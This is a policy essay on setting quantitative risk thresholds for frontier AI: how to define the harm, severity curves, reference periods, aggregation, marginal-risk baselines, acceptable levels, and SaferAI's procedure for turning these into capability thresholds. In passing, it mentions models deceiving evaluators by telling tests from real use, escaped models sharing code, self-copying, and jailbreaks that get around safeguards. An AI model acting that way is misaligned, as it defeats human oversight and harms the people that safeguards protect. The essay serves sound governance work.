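A limit of 1 in 1,000 per year means little without a definition of the events it covers. Two developers could announce the same limit even if one counted every cyberattack in which a model played some part and the other counted only attacks that killed thousands of people and would have failed without the model.

### What a complete threshold must specify

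GovAI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* discusses most of the choices involved in setting a threshold. The table below applies them to an example from Campos and colleagues, a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a large language model "enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure". The right-hand column is an invented version of the limit that specifies what the example leaves out.

| Item | SaferAI's example | A fuller version |
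|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Damage to critical infrastructure | Loss of power or water after a cyberattack |
| Unit of severity | None | At least a million people cut off for a day |
| Probability | 10% | 10% |
| Reference period | A year | Each calendar year |
| Territory | Not specified | Worldwide |
| Causal links that count | "Enables" | Attackers used the model and would have failed without it |
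| Total or marginal risk | Not specified | Increase over a world with only 2023 technology |

The differences between the loose and fuller versions can change the verdict on a model. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write a phishing email, and the resulting infection closes a water company's billing office for an afternoon. Under a loose reading, the chatbot enabled damage to critical infrastructure, but under the fuller version it did not, because nobody lost water. "An LLM" is also ambiguous, since it could mean any model on the market or only the developer's own.

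Campos and colleagues offer the example as a stopgap for harms that are hard to quantify. In the long run, they want developers to state both likelihood and severity as numbers, such as an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year.

Even documents that specify a severity can set very different thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be a catastrophe under this definition but would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm", which is hundreds of billions of dollars.

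The geographic area a threshold covers is simpler to define. In the US nuclear industry, the limit on risk to individuals covers people within one mile of a plant, and the limit on risk to groups covers the population within 50 miles. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think an AI threshold may not need a geographic boundary, because developers sell their services globally and a cyberattack can hit any connected system.

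### Which effects count

Lawyers often establish causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's action. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung treat this test as the minimum for AI, so a harm counts only if it would not have happened without the model. They doubt that the test is enough, because a widely used model contributes slightly to an enormous number of events. They suggest that a threshold could cover only first-order effects, which come directly from developing, deploying or using the model, though they concede that the line between these and other effects is blurry. Harm to users and harm by malicious users would then count, but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not.

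Some critics think that no such line can give a limit on "the risk from a model" a definite meaning. They argue that foundation models resemble electricity, which people use in so many ways that its producers can neither foresee all the consequences nor bear responsibility for them.

GovAI accepts the concern but replies that courts already face it in tort and criminal law, where causing harm does not by itself make someone liable. Regulators can likewise specify which effects are in scope, and could consider the type and amount of harm and whether someone could still prevent it at a later stage. GovAI considers the case for a threshold strongest when a single event could do large-scale harm and no downstream company, such as one that builds a product on the model, could be held accountable instead.

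This reply deals better with who is responsible than with what anyone can foresee. A regulator can limit a threshold to cyberattacks that cost over $1 billion, but an assessor must still work out how attackers might cause one. Limiting the rule to single large events also leaves out harms that build up in small amounts, such as bad medical advice given to millions of users, which would need a rule of their own.

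### Expected harm and severity curves

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. This makes different dangers easy to compare but hides how bad the worst case is.

Risk A, a hypothetical accident, has a 1 in 10 chance per year of killing 100 people. Risk B, a hypothetical pandemic, has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing a million. Each comes to 10 expected deaths a year, so a limit on expected deaths must allow both or rule out both. Over ten years, Risk A has about a 65% chance of happening at least once, and a country would recover from it. Risk B has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in that time, but it would kill 10,000 times as many people.

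A regulator can set a separate maximum probability for each level of severity. Risk managers plot such limits as a curve on an F/N diagram, a graph of frequency against number of deaths. According to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, regulators who limit deaths use several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than a single pair.

The slope of the curve shows how much worse the regulator considers one large accident than many small ones with the same total toll. GovAI gives the Dutch nuclear industry as an example of a steep curve, where the maximum yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths is 10⁻⁵/N². The table compares this rule with a less steep one that divides by N instead of N².

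| Deaths | N | Limit under 10⁻⁵/N² | Expected deaths per year at that limit | Limit under 10⁻⁵/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1 in 10 million |

Under the gentler rule, expected deaths at the limit stay at 0.0001 a year whatever the size of the accident. Under the Dutch rule, they fall tenfold each time the death toll rises tenfold, so the rule restricts large accidents more tightly than a limit on expected deaths alone would. Risk A exceeds the Dutch limit for an accident of its size by a factor of a million, and Risk B by a factor of 10 billion.

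The Dutch limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so ten times the deaths means a hundredth of the probability. GovAI's paper incorrectly describes it as falling "exponentially". An exponential rule would be much stricter. If the limit halved with every ten additional deaths, for instance, the maximum for 1,000 deaths would be about 10⁻³⁵ instead of 10⁻⁹.

Even a quadratic curve becomes hard to use at the severities that worry AI researchers. For a million deaths, the Dutch formula limits the annual probability to one in a million billion. Nobody could produce evidence that an AI system meets such a limit, so in practice the formula would forbid any activity with a credible path to a million deaths. Some people would welcome that result, but a regulator should know about it before copying the formula.

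Many regulators also distinguish individual risk, the chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance that a group dies in one event. An individual limit alone is not enough for AI. In a world of eight billion people, a limit of one in a million per person per year would permit about 8,000 separate deaths a year. It would also permit a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies together, because each person's risk is the same in both cases.

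### Per year, per model or per use

Nuclear regulators state risk per reactor-year and aviation regulators per flight hour. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours suits an activity in which each hour is about equally dangerous and a crash kills few people beyond those on board. The limit does not cap the total number of failures, which rises with traffic. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year exactly at the limit would have such a failure about once every 20 years, or once every ten years if traffic doubled.

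A limit per conversation or per task would work badly for AI. If a developer accepted a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per conversation and its users held a billion conversations a day, the limit would permit an average of one catastrophe a day. Also, because the danger comes from a tiny share of users, another billion daily conversations about recipes would halve the average risk per conversation but leave the total risk unchanged.

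A per-model limit matches when companies make decisions, but its strictness depends on what counts as a new model. A developer that replaced two large releases a year with eight updates could claim eight allowances instead of two. The limit also needs an end date. A company can withdraw a model hosted on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model after letting anyone download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that users can weaken such a model's safety protections by training it further after release. A per-model limit that covered only the launch period would miss these later changes.

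A yearly limit caps total risk regardless of how many models a company releases or how much people use them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note that 12 months also matches the business cycle, but they caution that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If a group begins work with a model's help in the month of its release and attacks three years later, an assessment of the 12 months after release would not count the attack. An assessor could instead count all harm that results from this year's decisions, whenever it occurs, but a longer forecast is harder to make.

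Risk is difficult to forecast even over one year. Most current risk models describe one likely attack on defenders whose precautions stay fixed, but real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues doubt that a single representative attack can represent a year's risk when AI is changing so fast. They suggest updating the models often or simulating both attackers and defenders, though they worry that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

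A regulator has to set a risk limit to match its reference period. A constant risk of 1% a year equals about 0.08% a month, so a limit of 1% a month would be roughly twelve times as lenient as a limit of 1% a year.

### Adding up years, models and developers

Several small risks can add up to a large one. If n risks each have probability p and are independent, meaning that whether one occurs does not affect the probability of the others, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

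| Situation | Calculation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One developer at 1% a year, over ten years | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ | 9.6% |
| Five developers at 1% each, over one year | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 4.9% |
| One developer, six models a year at 1% each | 1 − 0.99⁶ | 5.9% |
| Five developers at 1% a year, over ten years | 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ | 39.5% |

Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If five developers each took SaferAI's example of 10% as their own limit, the yearly chance that at least one of their models enabled the damage would be 41%. Keeping the total at 10% would require a limit of about 2.1% for each developer, which is why some proposals divide a society-wide limit into budgets.

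Independence is a strong assumption. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* points out that developers use similar technology, so if one system proves unsafe, the others probably will too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safety method used by the whole industry does not work. If it fails, each developer has a 10% chance of catastrophe per year, and if it works, there is no risk. Each developer's risk is still 1% in the first year, but the chance that at least one of five causes a catastrophe is 4.1%, compared with 4.9% if their risks were independent. For one developer over ten years, the chance is 6.5%, compared with 9.6% if the risk in each year were independent. The correlation lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe but makes it more likely that several systems fail at once.

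Developers can also affect one another's risk directly. According to the forum post, more competitors may mean more pressure to take risks. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI observe that two models, each with a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, could roughly double the risk posed by one, and that several escaped models might also exchange code or strategies. An assessor who studied each model alone would miss that possibility.

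Within a single attack scenario, correlation has the opposite effect and raises the risk, because an attack usually succeeds only if every step does. If two steps each have a 10% chance of success, the attack has a 1% chance when the steps are independent, but up to 10% when the same conditions make both succeed. Jackson and colleagues think such links are likely, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Most current risk models assume independence, rarely with any justification. Modelling the links is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five quantities to 45 for ten. An analyst who assumes independence throughout may therefore underestimate each attack's chance of success and overestimate the chance that at least one of several developers has a disaster.

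The number of scenarios under one limit also matters. US regulators of rocket launches used to set three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. According to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, they replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million) for all three together, to simplify licensing. The old limits add up to 90 in a million, so the overall allowance hardly changed, but the new rule is more flexible. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other dangers would have exceeded the old debris limit, but its total of 90 in a million is within the new one.

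*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that each AI company state a maximum risk for every domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and allows the same figure for all of them. A company that set a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each of four domains would accept a total risk of about 4 in 1,000. If it then split cyberattacks into attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks and kept 1 in 1,000 for each, it would triple the cyber risk it accepts without announcing any change. GovAI advises setting stricter limits for narrower categories.

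### Marginal risk and its baseline

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung usually prefer a limit on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds, for dangers that AI makes worse. A developer can hardly promise to keep the total risk of cyberattack below a limit, for example, because criminals attacked computer networks long before language models existed. If AI creates the danger, as when a system escapes human control, the risk without AI is zero, so marginal and total risk are the same.

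They insist on measuring the increase in absolute rather than relative terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, they note, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that raises the yearly chance of a major cyberattack from 2% to 2.2% increases it by only a tenth but adds 0.2 percentage points, while a model that doubles the chance of a rarer attack from 0.01% to 0.02% adds only 0.01 percentage points.

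To check a limit on marginal risk stated in percentage points, a developer needs to know the original probability, which removes much of marginal risk's appeal. Williams and colleagues explain that marginal risk is generally easier to measure because researchers can compare two situations without knowing the absolute probability of a catastrophe in either. A trial might find, for example, that novices with a model succeed at a dangerous task twice as often as novices without one. That result alone doesn't show whether the limit is met, because doubling a risk of 1 in 100,000 adds 0.001 percentage points, while doubling a risk of 1 in 100 adds 1 percentage point.

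*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI adds to risk in scenarios ranging from simple phishing to espionage by highly capable attackers. For each scenario, the researchers first estimate the risk if nobody makes significant use of AI, then the risk added if every attacker uses it fully. The result describes AI in general, so a developer would still have to work out its own model's share. Baselines without AI will also become harder to establish. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers build it into their ordinary work, leaving experiments with recruited participants as perhaps the only source.

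Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. Williams and colleagues list four baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the yearly chance of a very large cyberattack was 1% before AI, each new release adds 0.5 percentage points, and the limit on marginal risk is 0.6 points. The second release passes if it is compared with the company's previous model, but fails if it is compared with the world before AI, because the two releases together add 1 point.

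| Release | Yearly chance of attack | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the world before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Second | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Third | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

All four releases pass when the baseline is the previous release, although the chance of an attack has tripled. If the baseline is the world before AI, the second release fails. If the developer had made the whole advance in one release, that release would have failed under either baseline. One complaint in *marginal risk is bs* is that a developer can satisfy a marginal limit by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. The post mentions a cap on the rate of increase as a possible answer but reports no known proposal for one.

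*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies, finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use, and warns against a shift towards baselines that include existing AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the gradual rise in total risk "risk creep", but adds that fixed baselines could hold back careful developers if others carried on with weaker safeguards.

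European transport regulators use a moving baseline. Under a principle known by its French initials GAMAB, roughly "overall at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This rule holds total risk steady or reduces it when a new train replaces an old one, as is usually the case. It fits AI less well because a new model is often added to the existing ones, and attackers can choose among them all or combine them.

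Competitors' models are the most troublesome baseline for measuring marginal risk. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models with weak safeguards. If either company strengthened its safeguards, attackers would switch to the other's model, so the marginal risk from each company is close to zero, even though together they may have added a great deal of risk. Every company can make the same excuse, and several have written a version of it into their safety frameworks. The problem gets worse if companies also count models that rivals have yet to release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

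A reader's reply to the forum post gives an extreme case. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The overall chance of catastrophe is 89.3%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so each of the three can regard itself as the third, adding less than three percentage points to a risk that no one would call acceptable.

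The excuse also relies on assumptions about attackers. Copying a rival's weak safeguards leaves misuse risk unchanged only if attackers already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They expect the risk of accidents, such as a model giving harmful health advice, to grow with the number of people who use poorly protected models, whatever rivals do.

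Measuring risk against a fixed date, such as the start of 2023, prevents a company from discounting its model's risk because similar models already exist, but it can also attribute to the company danger that others created. If a rival has already released a dangerous model that anyone can download, a new model with the same abilities may add very little risk today but still count as a large increase over 2023. A developer could report both comparisons, so that readers see its own contribution and how far overall risk has risen. Someone would still need to monitor total risk, most naturally a regulator, since no single company controls it.

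The law has another way to handle shared responsibility. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Under the but-for test, each mine can escape liability because exposure at the other four would still have caused the cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions set the test aside in such cases and hold every mine liable. A risk threshold could similarly count an attack against the developer whose model the attackers used, even if a rival's model would have worked just as well.

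## Choosing the acceptable level of risk

Once a regulator or developer has defined the harm, the reference period and the baseline, it still has to choose a number for the acceptable level of risk. GovAI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* identifies three methods that regulators in other industries use: looking at the risks people already accept, copying limits from another industry, and weighing costs against benefits. Applied to AI, these methods can give limits that differ by a factor of thousands.

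### Risks people already accept

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the question "How safe is safe enough?" to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. In 1969, Starr concluded from people's behaviour that they accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from activities others impose on them. A pandemic started with the help of an AI model would mostly kill people who had never agreed to the risk, so by Starr's reasoning the stricter standard should apply.

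The US nuclear regulator also starts from existing risks. According to *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a forum post that collects numerical limits from many fields, the regulator aims for a plant to add less than 0.1% to people's background risk of early death or cancer. A similar rule for AI might start from natural pandemics. If pandemics that kill at least a million people begin three times a century, the yearly chance is about 3%, and the rule would allow AI to add 0.1% of that, or about 1 in 33,000 a year. The rule gives no usable figure for loss of control, because the background risk is zero and the limit would therefore be zero too.

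The same method can also produce a much laxer threshold. Raman and colleagues cite an estimate by Gryphon Scientific that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. Governments let the laboratories operate, so an AI developer could claim that society already accepts a yearly chance of such a pandemic as high as 1 in 560. But other experts strongly disputed the estimate. Few people have heard of it, so the fact that they live with the risk is weak evidence that they accept it.

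### Copying other industries

Existing limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, including some from British and Swiss rules. The Dutch nuclear formula gives one in a billion. A regulator who copied the laxest of these rules would allow 100,000 times as much risk as one who copied the strictest.

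Limits also differ in what they cover, as some of the forum post's examples show. The annual figures are based on a 75-year life for a bridge and a 70-year life for a person.

| Field | Stated limit | Rough annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| US bridges | Structural failure: 1 in 4,300 over the bridge's life | 1 in 320,000 per bridge |
| US air pollutants, people living near a plant | Cancer: 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1 in 700,000 per person |
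| US air pollutants, general public | Cancer: 1 in 1 million per lifetime | 1 in 70 million per person |
| US aviation | Catastrophic failure: 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | 1 in 114,000 per aircraft in constant flight |

Each of these limits applies to one bridge, person or aircraft among many. The United States has about 600,000 bridges, so if every one were exactly at the limit, about two would fail each year, and the country would cope. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and a single failure could affect the whole world. Applying the bridge limit to them would therefore ignore the circumstances that made it tolerable.

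The OECD site's article, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, urges caution about the analogy with nuclear power and aviation, and reports that participants in the Paris summit discussions saw difficulties in setting similar thresholds for AI. The forum post draws a stronger conclusion from the analogy's limits. It argues that people should tolerate much less risk of extinction from AI than of a skyscraper collapsing, because humanity would get no second chance, but it does not propose a figure.

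### Weighing costs and benefits

A regulator can estimate what society would gain and might lose from an activity, and allow the risk if the gains are larger. The result depends heavily on whose gains and losses count.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of three companies developing AI that will surpass human scientists. Going at full speed carries an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the companies agree on the pace that maximises their joint payoff, they slow down until the chance is about 6% over 69 months, or roughly 1% a year. This calculation covers only the companies' own stakes. Including what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner would raise the acceptable level of risk, but including the billions of other people whose lives are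 at stake would lower it, almost certainly by much more.

### A scheme with two limits

Some regulators set a fixed limit on risk and also weigh costs. In the scheme that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung describe, an activity may not go ahead if its risk is above an upper limit, whatever its benefits. If the risk is below a second, much lower limit, the operator does not have to reduce it further. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

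Ziosi and colleagues report an upper limit for the UK nuclear industry of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per plant-year and a lower limit of 1 in a million. A plant with a risk of 1 in 5,000 would have to become safer or close. A plant with a risk of 1 in 50,000 could operate only if its owner had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. Under British law, a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

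With a single limit, a developer whose risk is just below it has no reason to add another safeguard, even a cheap one. The middle zone gives the developer a reason to do so. The lower limit is less essential. According to the forum post, the US agency responsible for many large dams now considers the ALARP principle to apply at any level of risk.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, recommends ALARP for a different reason. The severity of an existential catastrophe appears infinite, so multiplying it by even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. ALARP seems to avoid this problem because it is based on what developers can reasonably do.

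The principle avoids only part of the problem, however. To decide whether a safeguard costs too much, someone must still put a value on the harm it prevents, and an infinite harm would justify any expense, including not building the model. Without an upper limit on risk, the principle would also let a developer release a very dangerous model after taking every practicable precaution, even if none of them worked well. Since reliable safeguards for the worst AI risks are scarce, the upper limit probably matters more for AI than for nuclear plants.

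### Three value judgements

According to GovAI, the limit depends on three value judgements, whichever method a regulator uses: how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be under uncertainty. A hypothetical example shows how much each judgement can change the limit. A model might enable an attack that kills a million people, and the regulator values each life at $10 million, so the attack would cost $10 trillion.

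Suppose the model brings society $20 billion a year in benefits. Expected losses equal those benefits when the yearly probability of harm is 1 in 500, so a regulator who simply balanced the two would accept any lower risk. But if a safer model could provide 90% of the same benefits, only $2 billion a year depends on this one, and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 5,000. A regulator who thinks imposing a death is worse than withholding an equally large benefit would set the limit lower still.

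Raman and colleagues restrict this kind of trade-off. They hold that no benefit can excuse failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid intolerable risks. For risks that are substantial but not yet intolerable, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing harms against benefits. This approach resembles the two-limit scheme.

The cost of safeguards determines how far below the upper limit a developer must go. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. A safeguard that halves the risk saves 50 expected lives a year, worth $500 million. The next halving saves 25, the one after that 12.5, and so on. If each halving costs $100 million a year, the first three are worth the money and the developer can stop at 1 in 80,000. If each costs $300 million, only the first is worth it and the developer can stop at 1 in 20,000. If a regulator required safeguards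 costing up to ten times the value of the lives they save, a developer paying $100 million per halving would have to continue to 1 in 640,000.

Accounting for uncertainty can make a risk limit stricter without changing the published figure. Raman and colleagues say a developer can compare either the average estimate of a measured increase in risk or the upper end of its plausible range with the threshold. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, the average estimate is 1 in 100,000, and the upper end is 1 in 5,000. The model passes if the developer uses the average estimate but fails if it uses the upper end. If the upper end stays 20 times the average estimate, the developer has to bring the average down to 1 in 200,000 to pass the stricter test.

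Their advice when the range overlaps the threshold is to run a larger study. In an experiment with volunteers, adding participants narrows the range, but a larger study does little to reduce uncertainty about how many terrorist groups will attempt an attack next year. A regulator has to decide how much that remaining uncertainty should count against the developer.

### What the Berkeley recommendations propose

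Raman and colleagues set out the broadest list of limits for AI, covering eight domains. In condensed form, a model presents an intolerable risk under these conditions:

| Domain | Recommended threshold |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature or technical manuals |
| Cyberattacks | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, puts attackers ahead of defenders, or exposes targets that were previously unaffected |
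| Autonomy | It can copy itself, carry out critical steps in improving AI models, substantially speed up sensitive research, or help develop lethal autonomous weapons |
| Persuasion and manipulation | It beats existing methods of stealing information or identities for fraud, or spreads misinformation that does immediate, severe harm |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
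| Toxic content | It produces illegal content on request, or its output has strong links to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds accepted industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace many jobs without adequate remedies, leaving large groups in poverty |

None of these thresholds includes a probability of harm. Several, such as the one for weapons, are capability thresholds, while the one for socioeconomic disruption describes an outcome. The wording also varies in strictness. Read literally, the rule on toxic content makes a model intolerable if it produces even one illegal image. The rule on weapons is much more open to interpretation because it uses the word "substantially", and Raman and colleagues define a substantial increase only as one greater than detectable. They present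 the list as a template and do not explicitly draw red lines. They write that each threshold would ideally also state a risk tolerance and a likelihood.

Raman and colleagues give figures mainly in their case studies. For weapons of mass destruction, a model crosses the threshold if it raises an attacker's chance of success at any relevant stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points. The same figure applies to the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan. A third test is whether the model takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance and the gain is at least 10 points. They deliberately set the threshold below the "severe" level, at which a non-expert performs like an expert. This margin matters most for models that anyone can download.

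Trials with volunteers can measure such gains, but the 25-point increase applies only if someone attempts an attack, so the yearly risk also depends on how often people try. The increase adds 2.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack if one group tries every ten years, but only 0.025 points if one group tries every thousand years.

Small gains can also compound over the stages of an attack. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 10% to 30% at each of four independent stages. Each 20-point gain is below the 25-point limit, but the chance of completing all four stages rises from 1 in 10,000 to 81 in 10,000.

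For deception, the figure is a 60% success rate at telling a test from real use, compared with 50% for guessing. Raman and colleagues have little confidence in that figure and suggest that regulators rely mainly on the wording in the table. For misinformation, they recommend limits that depend on the use, stricter for medical diagnosis than for advice on house plants, but give no general number.

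The recommendations are stricter than a limit on residual risk in two respects. Raman and colleagues recommend that some thresholds ignore safeguards, because users can get around safeguards or remove them by further training. They also suggest setting lower thresholds for dangers that are hard to defend against. Software companies can often patch a flaw quickly, but physical defences against a new pathogen take longer and cost more. A biological threshold might therefore need to be lower than a cyber one even if the expected damage were the same.

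### Other figures for AI

Few other publications attach a probability to an unacceptable AI harm. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving AI forecasting models access to developers' code, training runs and research notes so that they can continually estimate the chance of disasters. A high enough forecast would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause until the forecast fell. Abaluck writes that regulators would have to act immediately if the risk of extinction within a year exceeded 10%. He does not set the probability that would trigger regulation, and notes that even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown.

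The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal, as Gan describes it, would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government set a limit on it. In the project's worked example, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The 40% is the risk expected to remain, and nobody proposes it as acceptable. Gan represents the plan as a 12-month pause followed by 18 months of development. A 40% risk spread evenly over those 30 months is about 18% a year.

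| Source | Harm | Figure | Per year | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abaluck | Human extinction | Over 10% within a year | 10% | A level that clearly requires action |
| AI Futures Project, via Gan | AI catastrophe | 40% over the whole period | About 18% | Remaining risk in a scenario |
| Campos and colleagues | Damage to critical infrastructure | 10% per year | 10% | An illustration |
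| Campos and colleagues | $500 million in economic damage | 1% per year | 1% | A fictional example |
| Raman and colleagues | Attack with a weapon of mass destruction | 25 points per attempt | Unknown without the number of attempts | A recommended limit |

These figures are far higher than other industries' limits, often for much worse events. The forum post lists a 1 in 16 (about 6%) yearly chance of collapse as unacceptable for the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper. Abaluck's 10% chance of extinction is higher. The gap means that the proposals so far contain no considered answer to what likelihood of an AI catastrophe is acceptable. None of the yearly figures is a recommended limit, so the gap does not mean that AI researchers are unusually tolerant of risk.

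Abaluck shows how precise a forecast could be. One of his examples is the probability that a particular future OpenAI model, released without enhanced biological safeguards, contributes to an incident that kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029. He specifies the model, the harm, the deadline, the territory and the causal link, so a regulator would only have to add the maximum acceptable probability.

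### Severity figures without a likelihood

Companies and lawmakers have been more willing to state how much harm they consider catastrophic. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI uses 100 deaths or $1 billion. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 uses 50 deaths or $1 billion, the same figures as California's Senate Bill 53. Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gives no number and requires only "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects".

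A severity figure determines which harms a policy covers, but not how often they are allowed to happen. Two developers could both adopt the 50-death definition while one accepted a 1 in 10 chance per year and the other 1 in a million. Senate Bill 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, but readers could attach very different probabilities to those words.

A policy with a lower severity figure is not necessarily stricter, either. Suppose one developer allows a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an event that kills 100 people, and another allows a 1 in a million yearly chance of one that kills 5,000. The first developer has the lower severity figure but accepts one expected death a year from such events, 200 times as many as the second. But the second developer's policy would not cover an accident that killed 1,000 people.

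The pairs of figures also imply different dollar values for a death. If the two halves of each definition are equally serious, one death is equivalent to $20 million in damage under the Anthropic and California definitions and $10 million under xAI's. OpenAI's wording is vaguer but suggests roughly $100 million. A policy could therefore rank a deadly attack and an expensive one differently depending on which definition it used.

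### Who should set the level

GovAI and SaferAI both want regulators to choose the acceptable level of risk. A developer that would profit from a lax limit is badly placed to set it for the public. Campos and colleagues add that the process should be democratically legitimate. They point to aviation, where the regulator, not the airlines or manufacturers, decides how rare catastrophic failures must be. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries.

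Raman and colleagues agree that companies should not decide alone. They cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They propose that researchers and civil society assess the severity of harms to society, regulators decide how much is acceptable, and developers show their models stay within the limit.

Leaving the decision to regulators raises the question of which country's regulator should decide. Raman and colleagues observe that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. A limit set in Washington or Brussels would also determine the risk to people in countries that had no part in choosing it. An international limit would solve that problem, but governments would first have to agree on the value judgements.

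Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues ask each developer to set and document its own risk tolerance, consult the public, and seek guidance from regulators where available. They also ask any developer that departs significantly from other industries' norms to justify the difference, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. GovAI asks for less because, for now, it wants risk thresholds mainly to inform capability thresholds. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute similarly urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

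## Turning a risk threshold into capability and safeguard thresholds

To apply a limit such as a 1% yearly chance of a very damaging cyberattack, a developer must work out which results on tests of its models and safeguards would keep the risk within that limit. Campos and colleagues at SaferAI set out a procedure for this in 2025, and SaferAI and others have since tried to supply the necessary numbers.

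### SaferAI's procedure

The developer starts from its risk threshold and builds risk models of how an AI model could lead to harm. Nobody can model every route to harm, so Campos and colleagues advise developers to prioritize the most severe and probable ones. Developers should look for possible routes in published research and through open-ended red teaming, in which testers search a model for dangers that nobody has listed yet.

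The risk models then yield pairs of thresholds. The first is a value of a key risk indicator (KRI), usually a test score. The second is the value that a key control indicator (KCI), which measures the safeguards, must reach once the AI model reaches the KRI threshold. To choose the KRI, a developer might survey experts about which hacking task an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A benchmark made of such tasks would link scores to real-world risk, which most benchmarks don't do.

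Campos and colleagues suggest KCIs for several kinds of protection. They would measure protection against theft with security levels, ranked by who could steal the model, and protection against misuse by customers with the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They also want positive evidence of safety for models so capable that ability tests can no longer show they are harmless. No method could supply that evidence with high confidence in early 2025. A KCI lets a developer decide how much protection it needs before choosing filters, access rules or security measures.

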